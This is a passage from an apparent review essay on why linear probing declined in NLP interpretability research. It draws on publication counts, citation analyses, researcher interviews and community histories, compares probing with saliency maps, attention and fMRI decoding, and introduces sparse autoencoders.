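Removing the probe's direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers, so in this case the model did use something the probe had found, although the paper's title suggests a more negative result. The attempt to identify the important features from the probe's weights alone failed. A feature can match the weights closely and still contribute almost nothing, because it is rarely active. If its match, w · d_i, is 0.9 and its strength, f_i, is 0.1, it adds only 0.09 to the probe's score, while a feature with a match of 0.3 and a strength of 4 adds 1.2. Once Tiwari and colleagues took strength into account, 16 features chosen using only the probe and the activations had nearly the same effect as the whole direction.

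The features seem to make the model more likely to answer "True", whether or not that is correct, so the direction also doesn't appear to control honesty. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 of the features ranked highly by both measures changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues tested mainly one model at one layer, so the percentages may be quite different for other models or layers.

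## Counts of papers and citations

Counts of published papers show a steep fall in probing within research on syntax in language models. But in interpretability research across natural language processing (NLP), probing made up about the same share of papers in 2023 and 2024 as over the full decade from 2015. Both results may be right, because the counts cover different papers and define probing differently.

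### Probing in studies of syntax

The main evidence for a decline comes from *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a systematic review, meaning that the reviewers followed explicit rules for finding and selecting papers. They searched Google Scholar and checked the papers that six earlier reviews cited and the papers that cited those reviews. From 636 candidates, they kept the 337 that tested syntactic knowledge in transformer language models, with a cut-off of July 31, 2025.

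Graichen and colleagues divided the studies into behavioural, probing and mechanistic. Behavioural studies look only at a model's outputs, such as its choices between the paired sentences in BLiMP. Mechanistic studies investigate the model's internal workings in ways other than probing, though they may also use probes. The three types were fairly balanced over the years, except that probing shrank. The number of studies that probed bidirectional models such as BERT fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. The review has also given these figures as 24 and 9, about as steep a drop.

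The drop from 27 to 11 is probably not due to chance alone. If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.4% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence against chance, since the reviewers presumably picked these two years because the drop was so large.

Nor did the whole topic collapse in 2023. Tallying the review's list of included studies by year gives these approximate totals:

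| Year | Studies of syntax in transformers |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 |
| 2019 | 30 |
| 2020 | 49 |
| 2021 | 67 |
| 2022 | 53 |
| 2023 | 56 |
| 2024 | 40 |
| 2025 (to July) | 37 |

The number of syntax studies in the review's list peaks in 2021, but the review's text puts the peak in 2022, which may be because some papers have different preprint and publication years. By the list's dates, probing of bidirectional models fell from about half of all syntax studies in 2022 to a fifth in 2023. If syntax studies peaked in 2022, the 2022 share was lower, perhaps 40%, but probing still fell much more steeply than any fall in syntax studies overall.

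These figures are almost no use for tracing the rise of probing, because the reviewers left out studies that focused on LSTMs and other older designs, and so missed many of the early probing papers.

### Whether criticism caused the drop

Graichen and colleagues suggest that researchers may have turned away from probing as they became more aware of its limitations, and they cite the 2022 journal version of Belinkov's review. The dates fit this explanation less well than they first appear to. The review's preprint came out in 2021 and most of the other main critiques appeared in 2019 and 2020, so researchers who published probing studies in 2022 had had up to three years to read them.

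Criticism may still have caused the drop, but the timing is weak evidence for it. A project can easily take a year or two to reach publication, and a review in a leading journal may persuade people whom scattered papers did not. Criticism could therefore explain a drop in almost any year from 2020 to 2023.

Probing of BERT would probably have become less common even without criticism, because researchers were moving to GPT-style models. The figures of 27 and 11 cover only bidirectional models such as BERT, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on a GPT-style model, in November 2022. Of all the studies in the review, 59% tested only bidirectional models, 28% tested only GPT-style models, and 13% compared the two, but GPT-style models dominated the later years.

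The review contains hardly any probing studies of GPT-style models, though it should contain many if researchers had simply started using their probes on the new models. This is the best evidence in the review that something besides the change of models contributed to the decline of probing. Graichen and colleagues suspect a historical accident, because most of the work on GPT-style models dates from 2024 and 2025, when probing was already less common. This doesn't explain why probing had become less common.

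Practical obstacles may explain part of the gap. OpenAI did not release the parameters of GPT-3, so outsiders could test its answers but couldn't train probes on its layers. Behavioural tests are also easier to run on GPT-style models, which assign a probability to a whole sentence directly, than on BERT, which needs a workaround to do so.

How the reviewers sorted the studies matters even more. They put a study in the probing group only if it used probing alone. A study that combined a probe with other work on the model's internals went into the mechanistic group. In all, 147 of the 337 studies (44%) used probing in some form. Suppose a researcher published a probe's accuracy in 2020, and in 2024 published a similar probe together with an intervention. Only the first paper counts as probing, although the researcher followed Belinkov's recommendation and still uses probes. Cases like this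 could account for some of the measured decline. A yearly count of all 147 studies would be a better test of the decline than the count of probing-only studies.

Even so, syntax research did not widely adopt interventions. Graichen and colleagues report that 81% of methods are purely observational and 19% intervene. If these percentages refer to all 337 studies, about 64 of them intervened, fewer than half of the 140 in the mechanistic group. The review therefore often uses "mechanistic" for studies that look more closely at a model's internals but run no causal test.

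Researchers may also have lost interest because probing results were so similar. Of the 147 studies that used probing, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and the rate was similar for every kind of syntax. By 2022, readers would therefore have learned little from another probe showing that BERT encodes parts of speech. The 85% may partly reflect a tendency to publish positive results. Scores on behavioural tests varied more between phenomena. On BLiMP, the median score was above 85% for several kinds of agreement and below 75% for phenomena closer to meaning, such as quantifiers. Graichen and colleagues interpret this mismatch as further evidence that successful probing does not reliably measure how well a model represents or uses syntax.

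### The wider field of language processing

Syntax is a small part of interpretability research. Calderon and Reichart (2024) covered the field much more broadly in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*. They retrieved 14,676 papers from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, then used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to select the relevant ones by title and abstract and label each with its main type of method. This left 2,009 papers from 2015 to 2024, 1,495 of them in NLP. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model's choice of method for 92% of them.

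Within NLP, they found that the mix of methods was generally stable over the decade, with the biggest changes in two methods. Feature attribution, which scores each input word by its influence on the output, fell from about 45% of papers in 2017 to about 30% in 2024. Explanations that a model writes in ordinary language rose from about 10% to about 25%. The table gives percentages of NLP papers for the four most common methods. Papers count as using a large language model (LLM) if the abstract mentions a term such as "LLM", "GPT4" or "Llama", so a paper on BERT alone normally does not count.

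| Method | All papers, 2015–24 | Papers without LLMs, 2023–24 | Papers with LLMs, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32.8 | 37.4 | 19.4 |
| Explanations in ordinary language | 14.8 | 10.9 | 30.8 |
| Probing | 11.2 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 11.2 | 10.6 | 15.2 |

Probing's share of interpretability papers in 2023 and 2024 must lie between 10.6% and 11.4%, almost exactly its average for the decade. The share was also nearly the same whether or not a paper used an LLM. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that probing disappeared when researchers moved on from BERT. The number of interpretability papers doubled in the two years after LLMs arrived, so a steady share implies that the number of probing papers rose.

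But an average over ten years can hide a peak. If probing had risen from 5% to 18% and then fallen to 11%, the decade's average could still be 11%. Calderon and Reichart plot the yearly shares and call them stable, but a short, sharp drop would be hard to see in their plot. They smoothed the curves over a year and counted each year from June to June, so their 2023 includes half of 2022. Their data also stop in the middle of 2024.

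Calderon and Reichart's search probably missed much of the linguistic work. Its queries combined terms such as "NLP" or "language models" with words such as "interpretability", "explanation" and "black box", but not "probing". It could easily miss a study of how BERT handles grammatical agreement if the linguist who wrote it didn't call it interpretability. The totals suggest that it missed many such papers. Calderon and Reichart found 168 NLP papers on probing of every kind, while Graichen and colleagues, who covered only work on syntax in transformers, found 147 that used probing. The second total includes papers that used probes alongside other methods and covers one more year, but the totals are still far too close for the broader search to have been complete.

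So the broader count is good evidence that probing did not decline among papers labeled as interpretability research, but poor evidence about the linguistic studies in which probing first became common. The most natural way to reconcile it with the syntax review is that probing declined in linguistics while other researchers kept using it to study other properties. Neither study tracked the same researchers over time, so this is an inference.

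Probing accounted for 6.2% of the 514 papers from fields outside NLP, but for 64% of the neuroscience papers among them. In that work, researchers try to match a language model's representations to recordings of brain activity. The objection that a probe doesn't show what the model uses matters less there, because the researchers are studying the brain and using the model as a tool.

### Shares and totals in a growing field

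A method's share of papers can fall while the number of papers using it stays the same, and people often cite one measure when they mean the other. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) counted the interpretability and analysis papers at ACL and EMNLP, the two main NLP conferences. The count rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, a 78% increase and the fastest growth among the subject areas that existed throughout. A method used in a constant 11% of these papers would have gone from about 10 papers to about 18. If it had stayed at 10, its share would have fallen to about 6%.

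TrustNLP, a small yearly workshop on trustworthy language processing, is a more extreme example. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) classified all 144 papers in its proceedings by subject. One of the researchers and two language models labelled the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the researcher settled disagreements. The table shows how many papers dealt with explainability, a category that covers probing and much else. Papers could belong to more than one category.

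| Edition | All papers | Explainability papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| 2022 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 2023 | 28 | 2 | 7% |
| 2024 and 2025 together | 59 | 5 | 8% |
| 2026 | 41 | 13 | 32% |

The share of explainability papers fell sharply in 2023, mostly because the workshop more than tripled in size after ChatGPT, with new papers on privacy, adversarial attacks and whether models tell the truth. The number of explainability papers fell by only two. The lower share mostly reflects the arrival of other subjects, so it doesn't show whether anyone had stopped believing in a method. The early papers were also not mainly about probing. One, for example, trained a system to give a readable rationale for each relation it extracted from a text.

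Gupta and colleagues attribute the 2026 rebound in explainability to sparse autoencoders, linear probes and activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. They describe the change as a move towards "causal understanding of model internals". That description fits steering, but linear probes are still observational. They don't report how many of the 13 papers used probes, and 13 papers at one workshop are weak evidence of a trend. They also compared the workshop with about 2,000 papers on trust from four larger conferences and found a similar spread of subjects. This makes the workshop look less unusual, but it doesn't confirm a revival of probes.

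### Citations and reported influence

Papers can still influence researchers who have stopped imitating them, and citations are the usual way to measure this influence. Mosbach and colleagues built a citation graph of 185,384 papers from everything published at ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers that cited those or were cited by them. Between March and June 2024, they also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

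The survey asked respondents for up to five interpretability papers that had influenced their own work. Only 29 papers came up more than once. Probing was a theme in seven of them (24%), while interventions and mechanistic interpretability were each a theme in five (17%). Probing was also a theme in eight of the 50 most cited interpretability papers in the graph. In 2024, researchers still regarded probing papers as at least as influential as the work that had supposedly replaced them, although a difference of two papers is too small to support any ranking, and a paper can have several themes. Lists like these also favour older work, which has had longer to influence people. Respondents could have named probing papers that taught them the field in 2019 even if they never trained another probe.

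Calderon and Reichart report that NLP papers on probing had an average of 17.9 citations each, compared with 27.3 for mechanistic interpretability and 20.9 for interpretability papers in general. A few highly cited papers can raise such averages, and the figures don't adjust for a paper's age. They suggest that mechanistic work attracted more attention per paper, but probing could still have kept its share of the papers published.

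The survey's last question about the field was what was missing from interpretability research, and 42 people answered. About a quarter mentioned the lack of a big picture or a unified understanding. The next most common complaints were that the work is not useful in practice, does not improve models and gives no guidance on what to do. Four people (about 10%) said the field had no agreement on which methods are reliable.

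That last complaint is the closest to the technical case against probing, and it was much less common than doubts about what the research was for. Mosbach and colleagues do call for causal methods in place of correlational evidence. But the answers raise the possibility that researchers left probing because its results were of little use, which a better control task would not have fixed. Belinkov had made a similar point, noting that few improvements in models had come from probing. However, the respondents were talking about interpretability in general, and 41% of those surveyed were doctoral students, so their answers are weak evidence about why established researchers dropped probing.

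### What the counts leave out

Citation totals include every citation equally, whatever the reason for it. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell cited Hewitt and Manning's structural probe to question it, and their citation counts as much as one from someone who used the probe. Critiques are also cited for different reasons. A researcher may cite Belinkov's review to explain why a study uses interventions, or may cite it in a sentence on limitations and then report a probe's accuracy anyway. Citations of the review could therefore rise every year while probing became more common. For the same reason, a yearly graph of citations to the structural probe would not show when its use declined.

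Mosbach and colleagues tried to separate these motives using Semantic Scholar's automatic labels. Other papers cited the influential interpretability papers most often as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. Many of the citations also came from people who were not choosing an interpretability method. Within ACL and EMNLP, where each paper's subject area is known, 63% of the 2,283 citations to interpretability papers came from other areas. Citation counts also miss researchers who use a method without citing the work that introduced it.

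Publication venues have also changed. Mosbach and colleagues note that a vast amount of mechanistic interpretability work appears on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum and in blog posts from companies such as Anthropic. Their starting set of papers excludes these, along with machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR and the interpretability workshop BlackboxNLP. Graichen and colleagues also excluded blog posts, as well as theses. Counts based on NLP conferences captured most of the work on probing when it was done mainly by computational linguists, but they capture less of the recent work. The missing papers cover both probes and interventions, so it isn't clear which way they would move the trend.

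Searching for the word "probing" could also produce an inaccurate count. Hupkes and colleagues called their linear probes diagnostic classifiers, so the search could miss one of the best-known early studies. It could also include papers that use the word for something else. Calderon and Reichart list "probing sets" as another name for collections of difficult test sentences, which involve no classifier and no access to activations. Gupta and colleagues write that researchers in 2022 "probed" Delphi, a model built to make moral judgements, meaning that they asked it moral questions.

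Researchers also disagree about which probes count as mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues count a probe only if a causal test accompanies it. Gupta and colleagues include linear probes, and Graichen and colleagues include them when the same study also examines the model's internals in another way. The same paper could therefore count towards the decline of probing in one study and the growth of mechanistic interpretability in another. Probes used as safety monitors are even harder to find. The Gemini probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks don't concern syntax, so the syntax review could not include them, and a search for interpretability papers would find them only if their authors had described them as interpretability work.

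## Interviews and histories of why researchers changed methods

Paper counts show that syntax researchers published far fewer probing studies after 2022, but not why. The closest evidence about their motives comes from interviews on language research in general and from histories of interpretability by people who worked in it. These sources suggest three explanations: criticism persuaded researchers, the models they studied changed, or different people took over the subject.

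### A rush to apply a method, then a search for its flaws

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, as the number of probing studies was falling. They chose people from a range of career stages, institutions and research areas, and asked them to recommend others. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered how the field had changed during the person's career. The team then identified recurring themes, and a member who had not attended the interview labelled the material by theme.

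Interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an important paper comes out, researchers rush to apply the new method to every available task, until the easy projects run out and the results stop being surprising. One interviewee said that fine-tuning BERT for yet another task would probably give high accuracy: "And that's fine. That's the end." Researchers then look for the method's flaws, study its interpretability, bias or efficiency, or try new designs, until a breakthrough starts another rush.

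Most interviewees considered the early, obvious applications low-status but had good reasons to do them. Such work attracts citations. When asked to identify examples of their own, one researcher suggested sorting their Google Scholar page from most to least cited. These projects also usually succeed, which helps early-career researchers whose other projects are risky. Researchers who fear that another group will publish first have a reason to choose work they can finish quickly. Some interviewees thought reviewers favoured incremental work, and one said that papers that break with current methods get bad reviews, which is "fatal these days". Shared software also encourages this work, because "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, cited BERT.

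The early years of probing look like such a rush. Researchers applied much the same procedure to word vectors, translation systems, sentence vectors and the layers of BERT, and Barez and colleagues write that this work flourished between 2016 and 2019. But researchers began looking for flaws well before it ended. Zhang and Bowman published their results on untrained networks in 2018, the same year that Conneau and colleagues published their ten sentence tasks. In 2019 Hewitt published both the structural probe, with Manning, and control tasks, with Liang. Probing studies of syntax were still common in 2022, so researchers both used and criticised probes for at least four years.

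The end of the rush fits the interviews better. Syntax probes nearly always succeeded, so a researcher who had read none of the critiques might still have stopped because another positive result was hard to publish.

The cycle can also explain the drop in another way. Interviewees said that researchers turn to interpretability, among other things, once a new model has lost its novelty. Probing BERT would then have been part of the second phase of work on BERT, and would have faded when ChatGPT and prompting started a new rush. Because the cycle fits the drop in two ways, it is weak evidence for either explanation. Interviewees also disagreed about which phase scaling up models belonged to.

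The interviews also covered NLP in general rather than probing. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three publications in language or speech research, all of whom were at Western institutions. This leaves out many of those who quit. One interviewee described linguists who left NLP because its focus on machine learning alienated them. Departures like these would reduce the number of linguistic probing studies even if nobody changed their mind about probes.

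### Two communities studying the same models

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) attribute the change in methods to the people doing the research. They describe two communities that came to study language models separately. The older one consisted of NLP researchers who had been analysing linguistic structure in LSTMs since about 2016. Many of them had struggled to find an audience, but their first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL's main conference gave interpretability its own track.

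The newer community began in image recognition. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. He and other OpenAI researchers used the term in a series of posts that began in March 2020. Some of them moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. The work attracted people from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, who feared that AI could threaten human existence and hoped that understanding models would reduce the danger.

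Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, then gave millions in grants. MATS, a training programme in AI safety, has brought in many newcomers since 2021. Until mid-2023 the newer community published mostly on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, and met on chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some members argued against publishing because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. When they turned to academic venues, they preferred machine learning conferences and set up new workshops, such as one at ICML in 2024, while BlackboxNLP had difficulty attracting them. Many in the older community had not known that the newer one was growing.

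Once the newcomers' papers began to appear at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the papers repeated old work. In 2023 Belinkov wrote that a paper on reading and controlling models' representations failed to engage with about five years of earlier research. Jacob Andreas, another NLP researcher, wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, similarly credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to 2020 work by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues.

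The posts show that some NLP researchers were irritated, but not how often newcomers repeated earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe also come from the older community. The newcomers' use of probes is well documented, however. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the same complaints and notes that mechanistic researchers adopted probing, now often classified as a mechanistic method. Many of the newcomers had come from fields where nobody used probing, rather than having given it up because of its flaws. When they adopted it, they inherited its old problems, including the lack of causal evidence.

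According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many established researchers joined the newcomers in calling their work mechanistic because students, grants and attention were going to mechanistic interpretability.

### Whether weak evidence led researchers to interventions

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give a history of methods rather than communities. Transformers performed far better than earlier models and nobody knew why, which created a demand for explanations that probing met. But probing studies lacked consistent baselines, and researchers seldom used interventions to check their claims. Mueller and colleagues think this "likely encouraged researchers to search for more causally efficacious methods".

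The dates support only part of this account. Researchers probed word vectors in 2015 and translation systems in 2016, before the transformer existed. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe trained on an LSTM to correct that LSTM in 2018, a year before Hewitt and Liang published their control tasks. Mueller and colleagues also mention early interventions that had little to do with probing, such as forcing single neurons on or off in networks that generate images. Interventions therefore developed alongside probing and were not just a reaction to its failure.

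Some papers fit the account, such as Elazar and colleagues' work on amnesic probing. But Belinkov, who wrote the main review of probing's weaknesses, also co-wrote Mueller and colleagues' history, so that history is not independent evidence that his criticism changed what other researchers did.

Mueller and colleagues also point out that models grew enormously just as interventions became popular, which made interventions harder to carry out. This may be one reason interventions stayed rare in research on syntax.

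### Criticism, new models or new people

Some researchers who knew about the critiques changed their methods, including Elazar and colleagues. But most syntax researchers still only observed their models, and the newcomers took up probes after the main critiques had appeared, so criticism may not explain the decline. It seems to have raised the standard for claiming that a model uses a property, without leading most researchers to meet it.

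In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) favour the explanation that researchers changed methods because the models changed. Saliency maps suited networks trained to sort inputs into categories, because researchers wanted to know why a network had chosen a particular label. With models that learn from unlabelled text and can do many tasks, researchers wanted to know what the models had learned, so they turned to the models' internals. This helps explain why interest in saliency maps fell, but it implies that interest in probing should have risen, because probes read a model's internals. Davies and Khakzar themselves describe probing as one of the most popular ways to study what a model represents.

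The narrower argument that BERT went out of fashion is more convincing, but it does not explain why so few researchers moved their syntax probes to GPT-style models.

The arrival of new researchers explains why old criticisms had to be repeated and why probes reappeared under another name. It can't directly explain the drop in syntax studies, because the newcomers had not been writing them. For the number of those studies to fall, established researchers would have had to move to other subjects. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history makes that shift plausible but does not measure it.

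The drop most likely happened because probes were producing few surprising results and researchers were moving away from BERT. Criticism probably influenced what the more careful researchers did next, and the newcomers were responsible for much of the later return of probes. The evidence for these explanations is mostly the timing of the changes. A much better test would be to follow the people who published probing studies between 2019 and 2022 and record what they worked on afterwards.

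### Citing ever more recent work

Complaints about reinvention raise the possibility that researchers are forgetting the field's older papers. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) analysed the references of about 71,500 papers in the ACL Anthology. About 62% of the cited papers had appeared in the five years before the paper that cited them. The share that was at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021, the lowest level on record.

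Researchers disagree about whether the decline in citations to older work is peculiar to NLP. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, studied about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. In NLP, the average age of a reference fell from 10.9 years in 2013 to 6.2 in 2022. It also fell sharply in computer vision and machine learning but hardly changed in the rest of computer science. Nguyen and Eger attribute the fall to how quickly AI research produces new knowledge. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, compared 20 broad fields and found that citations to older work had fallen most in NLP, by 12.8% from their peak in 2015. Adjusting for the growing number of papers barely changed the result. But their adjustment only divides the average age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers, so it can't rule out Nguyen and Eger's explanation.

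The newcomers more likely missed the probing literature because it had appeared in venues they didn't read than because it was old. Belinkov's 2023 complaint was about the neglect of work from the previous five years or so, the period that NLP papers cite most.

Singh and colleagues' data are more useful for interpreting a fall in citations. Citations of a typical NLP paper peak the year after publication, then halve about every four years. At that rate, a probing paper from 2019 would be cited about half as often in 2024 as in 2020, even if nobody had lost faith in its method.

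### Saliency maps after 2018

If criticism can end a method's use, it should have done so in other fields with similar disputes. Saliency maps faced an objection much like the one Zhang and Bowman raised against probes. In the same year, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. One replaces a trained network's weights with random ones. The other trains the network on shuffled labels, so it can't learn any real connection between images and categories. A map that explains what a network has learned should look very different after either change.

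Some widely used methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without using the network. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed.

Researchers responded by building the tests into their work. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) appeared within a year, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects in pictures. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) includes them in its review of ways to evaluate saliency methods. Control tasks had a comparable effect on probing, at least among researchers who used them.

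Researchers then criticized the tests too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images used. It included experiments on images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation, one of the methods that had resembled an edge detector, passed this version of the test. The plain method it is based on also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer one over the other. Pimentel and colleagues similarly criticized Hewitt and Liang's control task, arguing that it rewarded the wrong kind of probe.

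Saliency methods became less popular but remained common. In Calderon and Reichart's count, feature attribution, the wider family that includes them, declined but was still the most common approach in 2024. Mechanistic researchers, whose field took its name partly to distinguish itself from saliency, have since started using such methods too.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses identified brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper reports that feature attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Because probing shares this failure with other methods, the failure alone can't explain why linguists dropped probing while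 other methods spread.

### The dispute over attention

Before transformers became standard, many text classifiers combined an LSTM with a single attention step, which gives each word a weight and takes the weighted average of the words' vectors. Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) argued against reading the largest weights as the reasons for a decision. It reported that the weights often disagreed with other measures of a word's importance, and that a completely different set of weights could often be found that left the prediction the same. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) recounts that Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero and found that the prediction often did not change.

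Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace that whether attention is an explanation depends on what counts as one. They proposed four tests for when attention can serve as an explanation. On some datasets, a classifier that gave every word the same weight did about as well as one with learned weights. Those datasets can't settle the question because the classifier doesn't need attention for them. In another test, they took the attention weights from a trained LSTM and fixed them in a simpler network that processes each word separately. The simpler network did better with these weights than when it learned its own, so the weights carried useful information. Deliberately altered weights, like those Jain and Wallace had used, did not perform well.

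The dispute over using attention as an explanation was not settled. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned why anyone would use attention when saliency methods already existed to measure how much each word matters. Two years earlier, Adebayo and colleagues had shown that the results of some saliency methods barely depended on the network. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the disagreement as unlikely to be resolved soon, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concluded that neither side had proved its case.

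Most of the experiments had used classifiers with a single attention step. Transformers have many attention heads in every layer, so the original question became much less important when researchers moved to transformers. Researchers still study attention patterns, but Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic work more often checks them with interventions, which suggests that the criticism had some lasting effect.

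### Decoding patterns in brain scans

Brain imaging is the closest comparison, because decoding a brain scan is a probing experiment with data from a brain instead of a model. A functional MRI scan records changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. Researchers train a classifier, usually a linear one, to tell from the pattern across voxels what a person was seeing or doing, then test it on new data.

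In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that being able to decode information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. One of their counterexamples is a study in which classifiers decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1, an early visual area, but only 65% from V5. Yet V5 specialises in motion and most of its cells respond to a particular direction, while fewer than half the cells in V1 respond to motion at all. The classifiers may have relied on the way responses happen to be spread across V1, which the rest of the brain may not use. Comparing probe scores between layers of a language model could mislead researchers in the same way.

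A low probe score can also mislead. Single neurons in one area of the macaque brain clearly distinguish individual faces, but researchers could not decode a face's identity from scans of that area.

Neuroscience has a similar dispute over simple and complex probes. Kamitani and Tong, who pioneered decoding from the visual cortex, warned that nonlinear classifiers might reveal more about the classifier than about the brain. Many researchers therefore trusted linear classifiers, because they thought a neuron could combine signals in roughly the same way. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will still use any difference it can find, whether or not the brain uses it.

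de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, put the problem in terms of who receives the signal. A pattern may inform the experimenter without informing any other part of the brain. They discuss an experiment by Williams and colleagues, who decoded the category of a shape from several visual areas. Only in one of them, the lateral occipital cortex, did the decoding results go along with whether the person answered correctly. This is better evidence of use, but it is still a correlation, much like Giulianelli and colleagues' finding that their probes did worse on sentences where the LSTM later preferred the wrong verb.

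De-Wit and colleagues do not object to decoding when the experimenter is the intended receiver, as when doctors want to know whether a patient in a coma is conscious. Probes that flag dangerous requests serve a similar purpose.

Brain researchers kept using decoding after these critiques, and not all of them changed how they interpreted the results. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, from 2020, warns that a powerful decoder might classify images from recordings of the retina, even though that is not the retina's function. But *Canonical template tracking*, from 2023, still states that decoding above chance "informs us of the *content* of brain representations".

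Brain decoding may have lasted partly because the alternatives are crude. Researchers can disrupt part of a living person's brain with magnetic pulses, but de-Wit and colleagues note that a standard pulse disturbs every signal in the area that might carry the information. By contrast, someone who doubts a probe's result on BERT can edit a single vector and run the same sentence again. Criticism may have affected probing more than brain decoding because probing had this more practical alternative, even though most syntax researchers never adopted it.

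## Sparse autoencoders and causal methods under the same tests

Critics of probing objected mainly that a probe can score well on an untrained network and that it can find information the model doesn't use. Many researchers turned to interventions and, from about 2023, to sparse autoencoders, which sort a model's activations into features without labels. Others have since tested both methods in similar ways, and both have failed some of the tests. Sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes in several of these tests.

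### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model seems to represent far more concepts than an activation vector has entries, so a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate them. Its encoder turns a vector h into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions, d_i, each multiplied by its strength, and a constant vector b:

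rebuilt h = b + Σ z_i d_i

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise this loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, the second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives a general form of this loss that allows other penalties in the second term.

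In an invented example, h is (3, 4), b is zero, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both rebuild h exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for the first solution and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second, so training favours the one that uses a single feature. Lowering the third strength from 5 to 4.95 reduces the loss further, to 0.4975, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. The penalty therefore makes features look weaker than they are. Some newer designs replace it with a fixed number of features per input (TopK) or a learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU).

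The features have no names at first, so a language model usually reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a short description, such as "mentions of living rooms".

SAEs are as observational as probes. Researchers train them on recorded activations, and neither term of the loss depends on how the network uses those activations. A feature's strength is usually a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, set to zero if it falls below a threshold, so each feature is much like a linear probe trained without labels. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) therefore rates SAE features and their descriptions as evidence of association only.

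Changing a feature and watching the output is an intervention, but a careless version can mislead. If a researcher feeds the network an edited reconstruction, the network also loses everything the SAE failed to rebuild, and that loss may itself change the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a safer version that leaves the original vector in place and adds only the change in the edited features:

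new h = h + Σ (new z_i − z_i) d_i

### Features found in random networks

An SAE ought to find more in a trained network than in a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model and on several random versions of it. One was the model before training. Others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, with or without the original word vectors.

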